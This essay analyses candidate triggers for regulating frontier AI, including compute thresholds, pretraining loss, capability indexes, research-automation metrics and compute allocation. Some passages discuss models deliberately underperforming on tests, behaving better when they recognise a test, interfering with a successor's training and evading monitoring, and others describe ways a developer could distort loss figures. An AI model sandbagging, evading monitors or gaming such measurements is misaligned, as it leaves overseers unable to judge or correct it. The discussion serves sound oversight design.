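Training compute also doesn't measure how well a developer has protected its model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models were below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. US government testers found these models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar American models.

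Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science and technology office, described a dilemma in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. If officials leave the threshold where it is, cheaper compute brings more companies under the law. If they raise it to spare those companies, they miss models that reach the same ability with less compute. Ball thought a threshold was good enough for getting the four leading American companies to talk to the government, but a poor basis for lasting duties that cost developers money.

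Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a model's training compute will get harder to define. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious point at which its training ends. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a better architecture, then train a successor that stays below the threshold, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the successor. If states answer such questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

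Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure, but they doubt that the alternatives are better. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, argues that officials need a way to choose which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Testing every new model would ruin many start-ups, and most of the tests would be wasted on obviously harmless models. Officials could count a model's users instead, but only after its release, when it may be too late. The article suggests setting the threshold just above the compute of existing models and raising it each time a new generation proves safe.

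That plan assumes that new dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute. This was a fair assumption in 2024, but Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The argument about the cost of testing doesn't depend on this assumption and still holds. The argument about timing is weaker, because some alternatives don't have to wait for a model's release. For example, a company knows its research budget before it starts training.

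### Changing the number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any threshold come with a way to update it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold by delegated act, without a new law, though the Commission has so far left it at 10^25. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and either can extend this by another three. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so the Commission could keep up if it acted regularly.

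California reviews its definitions every year, but lawyers and researchers have disagreed about the review's purpose. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents it as a guard against scope creep, in which the law gradually covers more developers than the legislature intended. Preventing that means raising the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment, writing in the same month, saw the review as a response to risky models that take less compute to train, which means lowering the threshold.

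Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10^25 operations in a framework published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that would be covered.

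Under the framework, a covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders. This would close much of the gap in California's law, which lets a large developer leave out a strong model that took little compute to train. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, says the rules should apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

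If the compute needed for dangerous models falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of that decline. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

### Would a lower number hurt small companies?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked the 10^25 threshold twice. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post on X in which he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold was about a hundredth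 of the compute used to train leading models and argued that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with leading models, at least for Claude. Any model that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the proposed threshold. But Sacks would be right about small companies if compute were the only condition. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time, and cheaper chips have probably cut that to about $4 million.

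The framework's size condition largely resolves this objection. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget could train any number of models using more than 10^25 operations each without becoming a covered developer.

Sacks was criticising the draft bill, though, which is separate from the framework. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language but doesn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. The draft therefore probably contains the size condition. If it doesn't, Sacks's objection is strong.

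Even with a size condition, the law might cover many more companies in time, as Sacks implied with the word "eventually." More software companies will earn $500 million a year from AI as they build it into their products, and cheaper compute will let more of them train a model above 10^25 operations. Anthropic's framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but not for the industry's growth, though it recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

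*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft bill for being too rigid. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. A compute threshold that only Congress could change would go out of date quickly.

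### A threshold that moves by itself

Cohere's primer suggests dynamic thresholds, which would adjust automatically. A threshold could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. This would keep the number of covered models fairly stable. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer because another company trains a bigger one. If Anthropic's next training run takes 1.5 × 10^27 operations, as Nesov guesses, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 and exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

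The other option is to set the threshold in effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as well as operations. For a threshold T, in a year when methods are E times as efficient as in the reference year, the law would cover a model trained with C operations if:

C × E > T

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the limit on actual operations falls by the same factor. Officials could pick a value of g and publish the limits in advance, so developers would know what limits to expect. But published estimates of g range from 3 to 60, and a badly chosen value would soon make the limit far too high or too low.

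An average also hides differences between developers. With a threshold of 10^26, the law would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations if its developer's methods were six times as efficient as the reference, but not if they were only three times as efficient.

To find out which is true, a regulator would need to know how much compute the reference methods require to match the company's model. Developers make such comparisons when they choose between methods, usually by training a series of small models and extending the trend. They rarely publish the results, which competitors could use. METR saw some of this evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. A developer near the threshold would also have a reason to understate its efficiency. The regulator could test the finished model instead, but would then lose the early warning that makes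 compute useful.

According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, an early draft of California's SB 1047 also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they were likely to perform as well as models trained with more than that in 2024. Developers would have had to predict how their models would perform. Transformer supports this kind of clause but calls it "a bit of a fudge".

A later version moved the other way, covering only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute. As Ball notes, a fixed dollar minimum raises the compute threshold as prices fall. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, it would have bought about 2.4 × 10^26 by 2026. The change protected small companies, but would have exempted increasingly capable models each year.

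### Regulating large developers

The three state laws already have a revenue test of $500 million a year, but it applies only to developers that the compute threshold covers. The National Law Review notes that California's test includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer's size the main trigger for regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. This would include a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet, which a revenue test would miss. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. A drug takes years to develop and changes little after approval, so it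 makes sense to regulate each drug separately.

Such a law wouldn't have to define training compute or decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities they found in any model they were training or using. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a single model, such as weak protection of valuable algorithms, or hundreds of small models working together. Since companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods, the legislature wouldn't need to update the trigger as often.

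Companies might try to divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, for instance in banking and labour law. Such splitting would also be easy to spot, because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. It may be harder to decide which spending counts as advanced AI research when a company also works on search, advertising or self-driving cars.

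Small, efficient developers would escape regulation. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, $1 billion would pay for about 14 training runs at the American threshold, so a company could build a very capable model on a fraction of that budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They think strict rules on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

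State projects would escape as well. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and its spending may be secret.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's activities under the law. This would fix one gap in California's law, since a company that had trained such a model would also have to report on its later, more efficient ones. A company that had always stayed below the threshold would still have no duties.

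### Registering the hardware

Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. A register of such clusters doesn't rely on developers to report their training runs, and it can alert officials before training begins. It could also include the country's own government laboratories.

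But a register lists hardware, not models, and the hardware's owner is often a cloud company that doesn't know what its customers are training. A cluster just below the registration limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A lower limit would cover more of these clusters, but also more universities and ordinary businesses.

To deal with this, SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to have procedures for any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, according to the California Legislature. Ball objected that people could see from such a rule how to avoid it, by splitting a training run among several data centres. King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a 2026 package of federal bills from Senator Warner that would place frontier models and the data centres behind them under mandatory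 federal oversight.

### One efficient developer under each rule

Suppose a start-up trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It has revenue of $40 million a year and spends $150 million on research, including about $35 million on this training run. It rents 7,300 H100s from a cloud company for 100 days and trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Rule | Does it cover the start-up? | Reason |
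|---|---|---|
| Present state laws | No | The model is below 10^26 operations |
| Threshold of 10^25, no size condition | Yes | The model is five times above it |
| Anthropic's framework | No | Revenue and research spending are too low |
| A tenth of the largest run, if that is 1.5 × 10^27 | No | The threshold would be 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 in effective compute, two years after the reference date, if g is 3 | Yes | Effective compute is 4.5 × 10^26 |
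| $1 billion in research spending | No | The start-up spends $150 million |
| Register of clusters above 10^20 operations per second | No | The rented chips reach about 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Register of clusters above 10^19 operations per second | Only indirectly | The cloud company registers the chips, not the model |

The start-up's model could be strong, like the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Only two of the rules cover the start-up itself. One is based on effective compute and needs an estimate of efficiency that officials would struggle to check. The other is the plain threshold of 10^25 operations, which Sacks opposes, and adding a size condition to protect small companies would exempt this start-up.

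Lawmakers could avoid part of this conflict by basing duties on company size, as California already does above 10^26 operations. At 10^25 operations and above, they could require every developer to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but require only large companies to have safety frameworks and outside evaluators. These costs would still weigh more on small companies than on large ones, as Sacks argues, but a report is a small expense for a company that has just spent $35 million on a training run.

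## Could pretraining loss replace compute as the trigger?

A threshold in effective compute only works if officials can tell how efficient each developer's methods are. Pretraining loss avoids that problem because it directly measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it wasn't trained on. A developer can lower it with more compute, better data or a better design. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss to set shared limits on their training. Most of the debate since has been about voluntary limits, but a government could also use loss to decide which models need attention.

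### From probabilities to a single number

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. A tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that really did come next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each one, and averages the results:

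L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model assigned to token i. Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. Suppose we score two models on a text that begins "After lunch" and continues "it rained all day".

| Next token | Model A's probability | −ln(p) | Model B's probability | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
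| rained | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| all | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| day | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.15 | | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | | 3.16 | | 2.07 |

Model A's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among three equally likely tokens, and model B's is roughly that of a choice between two. A real test uses far more text, but the calculation is the same.

If both models took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, a compute threshold treats them the same even though B's developer had better methods, whereas their losses differ. Using loss also avoids some arguments about what to count. For example, if a model learned from a larger teacher during pretraining, officials wouldn't have to decide whether to count the teacher's compute, because any benefit would show up in the student's loss.

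### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of AI developers' many techniques harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on compression, so loss could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence even if AI systems do most of the research.

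*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. At the same time, Pachocki expects today's main ways of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

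Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. They would also set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

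Pachocki names four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Different developers' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A loss of 0.7 doesn't tell an official whether a model could help someone build a weapon.
- Loss leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
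- The floor is unknown. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go.

### What OpenAI's figures show

Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a part of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, ordered by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.7 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one.

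Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration very striking but leave its meaning open, discussing several hypotheses and what further data would help choose between them. The acceleration certainly doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. METR estimated a twofold acceleration for Anthropic, relying mainly on capability scores.

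In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) criticises METR for omitting what gw considers the default explanation, which is that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The steep part of the curve would then reflect catching up, and might not last. OpenAI's figures give this some support. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because o1 was built on GPT-4o, so part of the flat stretch may reflect OpenAI reusing an old pretrained model.

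The measurements also have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the curve may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. One of his criticisms is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code even if they were no better at anything else.

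Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, covering its models since Claude 1 in 2023. The curve also falls over time, and 机器之心 reports a particularly large drop for the unreleased model from November. That makes it a little less likely that the recent acceleration is limited to OpenAI. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, tests on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

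### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's curve appeared in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he raises three objections to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists these figures:

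| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss that tightened gradually would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

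Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily distort pretraining loss. A company could change its training set-up or the format of the test so that loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

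A developer could also hide progress with a less drastic trick, by training its model to reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token. Every real token's probability would fall by a tenth, raising the loss by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. That would hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, or nearly five years at its earlier one. The developer could then block the token when serving customers and get the original model back. An auditor would spot this quickly, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. They also think it may be unclear what counts as cheating, for example when a developer changes its tokenizer or trains its models to predict several tokens at once.

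Finally, a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. A badly designed task can reward the wrong behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence for the post's argument as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no solid science of alignment yet. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much more dangerous extra reinforcement learning would make models of equal ability.

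Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much would a limit slow development?

Kaplan's first objection depends on how fast models can improve while their loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this for 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a straight-line relationship:

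capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the yearly improvement among models of equal loss, which came to 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of the progress would have continued with loss held constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit on loss could slow progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov isn't sure they do. The open models came from companies that were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. Companies under a limit would put all their effort into post-training and might improve faster that way.

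Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least a few months. They conclude it would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They think today's pretrained models may already be strong enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit.

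Their other main worry is what they call an overhang. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods during the pause without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement or the agreement ended, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, and that the time gained may be worth it. They would like the proposal much more if it also limited research into pretraining methods.

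In a more critical comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers capping the compute that companies use for research or delaying the use of new models, and doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

### Loss as a legal trigger

A developer whose model crossed the trigger could keep training, so unused methods wouldn't accumulate as they would under a limit. It would have to report the model, test it or admit outside evaluators. It would also have less reason than under a limit to distort its figures or switch to reinforcement learning, at least if these duties were light.

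The figures for o3 are still a problem. A trigger at a loss of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3. A trigger at 0.91 would have covered both, but also GPT-4o, a much weaker model. For a first filter, covering a weaker model is better than missing a more capable one. This is also a reason to apply the trigger to a pretrained model and everything the company later builds from it, much as the European Commission treats everything from one large pretraining run as a single model. Once GPT-4o had met the trigger, o1 and o3 would probably have been covered automatically.

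A loss trigger should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because better pretraining methods that let a developer build a more capable model with the same compute also lower its loss. Only improvements made after pretraining would not be reflected in the loss. By Ivanov's estimate, though, those would make models just outside the trigger about seven points more capable each year, slightly more than the gap between o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index.

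### A fair and secret test

A law could not simply adopt Pachocki's figure of 0.7, because it applies to OpenAI's code and tokenizer. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 1,100 tokens and the other into 1,400, the losses per token are 0.91 and 0.71. The second model's loss is close to the level Pachocki considers dangerous only because its tokenizer splits words into smaller pieces.

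This is easy to correct by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov used a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and tested all 19 models on the same nine datasets of web pages, code and other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. Results on the three kinds of material agreed closely, which suggests that Ord's worry about code may not matter much, though individual datasets agreed less well.

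Training data is harder to correct for. In their study of pretraining progress, Patel and Han decided against using loss on a fixed dataset because their models had been trained on different data, which would have made the comparison unfair. A model trained on many court judgments would predict legal text well without being more capable in general. A broad test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and a test of text is of little use for assessing a specialised model trained on, say, protein sequences.

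Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. The set would have to be secret, because a company that had seen the texts could avoid the legal trigger by training its model to predict just those texts badly. With ordinary benchmarks, the usual worry is that companies will train on the questions to score higher. Officials would also need to replace the texts from time to time. They could run an older open model on both the old and new sets to see whether the new one was harder, then adjust the trigger.

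### Access and timing

Measuring the loss takes very little compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, running 10 million tokens through a model with 400 billion parameters takes 8 × 10^18 operations. A server with eight H100s could do that in about 20 minutes, whereas capability tests can take weeks of skilled work.

To measure pretraining loss, officials would need the model as it was after pretraining, along with the probabilities it gives to each token, and companies rarely let outsiders use that version. If a company ran the test on its own servers, it could record the secret test texts. If it handed over the parameters, they could be stolen from the officials as well as from the company. An evaluator working inside the company could run the test under supervision and check that the model was the one behind the company's products.

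Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators this kind of access. People from several outside organisations would see internal systems and data much as the company's own risk assessors do, and would monitor key measurements. The three measurements that Anthropic published there cover AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. They don't include loss, but it would fit the arrangement. Companies regard their loss as commercially sensitive, and Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's gives competitors a clearer view of its position, but an evaluator could tell the government only whether a model had crossed the trigger. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that such arrangements can work even when the company removes most of the underlying evidence from the public version.

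None of this helps with a developer that refuses to cooperate. Training with large amounts of compute requires chips and electricity, which officials can look for from outside, but a low loss leaves no physical trace. Anyone can test a foreign model if its developer publishes the pretrained version, but officials can't test one that a foreign company or army keeps to itself.

Loss is also known later than compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts. A developer can forecast loss from smaller training runs, but officials would find the forecast hard to check, and by the time they could measure the actual loss, the model would already exist and could be stolen. Still, a developer can measure loss during and at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning, internal use or release. A loss trigger could have alerted officials to the unreleased Claude models of August,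 September and November 2026 while they were still inside the company, whereas a law triggered by release would have missed them.

So loss would work better as a second filter than as a replacement for compute. A law could require developers to notify the authorities if they plan to use more than 10^25 operations, and an evaluator could then measure each model's loss after pretraining. Suppose the start-up from the previous section, which used 5 × 10^25 operations, reached a loss that the reference methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match. Its pretraining was then about six times as efficient, and officials would have the estimate of effective compute that they otherwise lack. They would still have to test the finished model to find out what reinforcement learning had added.

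## Could capability tests and reports from inside developers be the trigger?

Training compute and pretraining loss are useful to officials only as clues to what a finished model can do. A law could impose duties based on more direct evidence, such as a high score on a capability test, a sharp speedup in a company's research, or an alarming inspection finding or incident report. Companies and outside evaluators produced all of these kinds of evidence in 2026, mostly under voluntary agreements.

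### Testing what a model can do

Some tests, such as AISI's simulated attack on a company network, measure a specific danger. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general ability. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, with the method Ho and colleagues used to compare old and new models. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% on one that is ten points easier, and 27% on one that is ten points harder. A model that scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160 therefore has a capability of 150. Real scores rarely imply exactly the same capability, so the index uses the capability that best fits all of them.

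Capability scores can be very uncertain. In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.5 to 152.5. Fifteen models, including o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, have intervals that contain 145. If a law had set its trigger at 145, the developers of all fifteen could have disputed whether their models reached it.

A general ability score can also miss danger, because a model with an average score could still be unusually good at chemistry. An index is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine closely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government track frontier models with an index like the ECI and use the results to adjust limits on companies' compute. The index would include some private benchmarks, which are harder to game.

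Any trigger based on tests is difficult to use because officials must choose which models to test before they know the results. Testing every model would cost too much, which is why lawmakers turned to compute. Public benchmarks help with released models, because researchers can run them cheaply and officials can save the longer tests for models that score high. But an unreleased model has no public score unless its developer provides one.

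EU law already allows this, because the European Commission can use benchmark results, among other criteria, to designate a model below its compute threshold. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations matched the leading models on public tests, the Commission could give its provider the same duties as the providers of those models. But the Commission would have to know about the model, and by the time public scores exist, the model is usually on sale or free to download. The American state laws don't give officials this power.

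Even a test shortly before release may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. While only employees have access to a model, it might also interfere with the training of its successor. Some of the risk also comes from the company's procedures, which testing the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model.

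Good tests are also getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Evaluators need people to attempt such tasks to measure their difficulty, and each attempt now takes several working days. Evaluators also have to give the model a large enough token budget, or it will look weaker than it is.

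A developer that wanted to stay below a trigger could train its model to do badly on the tests. The model might also distort the results without the developer intending it. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, for instance because the situation looks artificial, and then behave better than they would in real use. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, while the concern with tests of ability is that a model might deliberately hold back. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they also need records of how the model behaves when doing real work, and most of those belong to the developer.

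### How much of the research AI does

A company that is automating its research may soon have much stronger models. Tracking that automation could therefore give officials a warning before anyone trains a dangerous model. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

Companies have also published many related figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers code and research up to May 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours worked by agents and employees. OpenAI published two reports called *Research acceleration*, in September and November.

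| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (spring 2026) |
| Anthropic: Claude's success on the most open-ended tasks | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: agent hours for each employee hour | No figure | 6 (August 2026) |
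| OpenAI: research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

The numbers are rising quickly, but most of them would make poor legal triggers. Anthropic says counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Another Claude model judged whether Claude had succeeded at the open-ended tasks. Anthropic also tested research judgement, and its best model in April chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. But the test used only 129 moments, all picked because the researcher had taken a detour, so the result doesn't mean Claude has better judgement in general.

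OpenAI's reports show that whether a capability trigger is met depends heavily on how it is defined. In the September report, the company said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November report, it estimated that its agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

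Even an accurate figure for how much faster researchers work is hard to convert into a rate of progress. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Progress depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms probably have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is that labour must become about ten times as productive.

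Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold. An official who saw only that number might think the company was advancing twelve times as fast, though the best outside estimate is twice as fast. A trigger based on overall progress, like the twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, avoids this mistake.

Such a trigger still leaves the company a lot of room for judgement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers from that private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A law would have to specify who makes the estimate and what happens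 when its range includes the threshold.

It would also need common definitions, so that companies can't each pick the most flattering measure. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share its data with OpenAI and others, which might help.

Another possible trigger is too little human review of AI agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much of its agents' output Anthropic can use. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A law could require developers to report when people review less than a certain share of agents' actions. But a company could meet that minimum by having employees approve work they had barely read.

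### How a company divides its compute

How a company divides its compute is easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Outsiders can estimate a company's total from its data centres and contracts, and an auditor with access to its records can see how much goes to training, experiments and customers. If a company moved a large share of its chips from serving customers to research, officials could ask why before the research produced a new model.

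Lifland and colleagues would limit how companies divide their compute. In their example, companies must use at least 70% of it to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 5% is 50,000, which could perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Even under this very strict limit, a leading company could train a model with more than three times the compute of the American threshold. The split is therefore a poor guide to what any one model can do, though it is a useful sign of where a company is heading.

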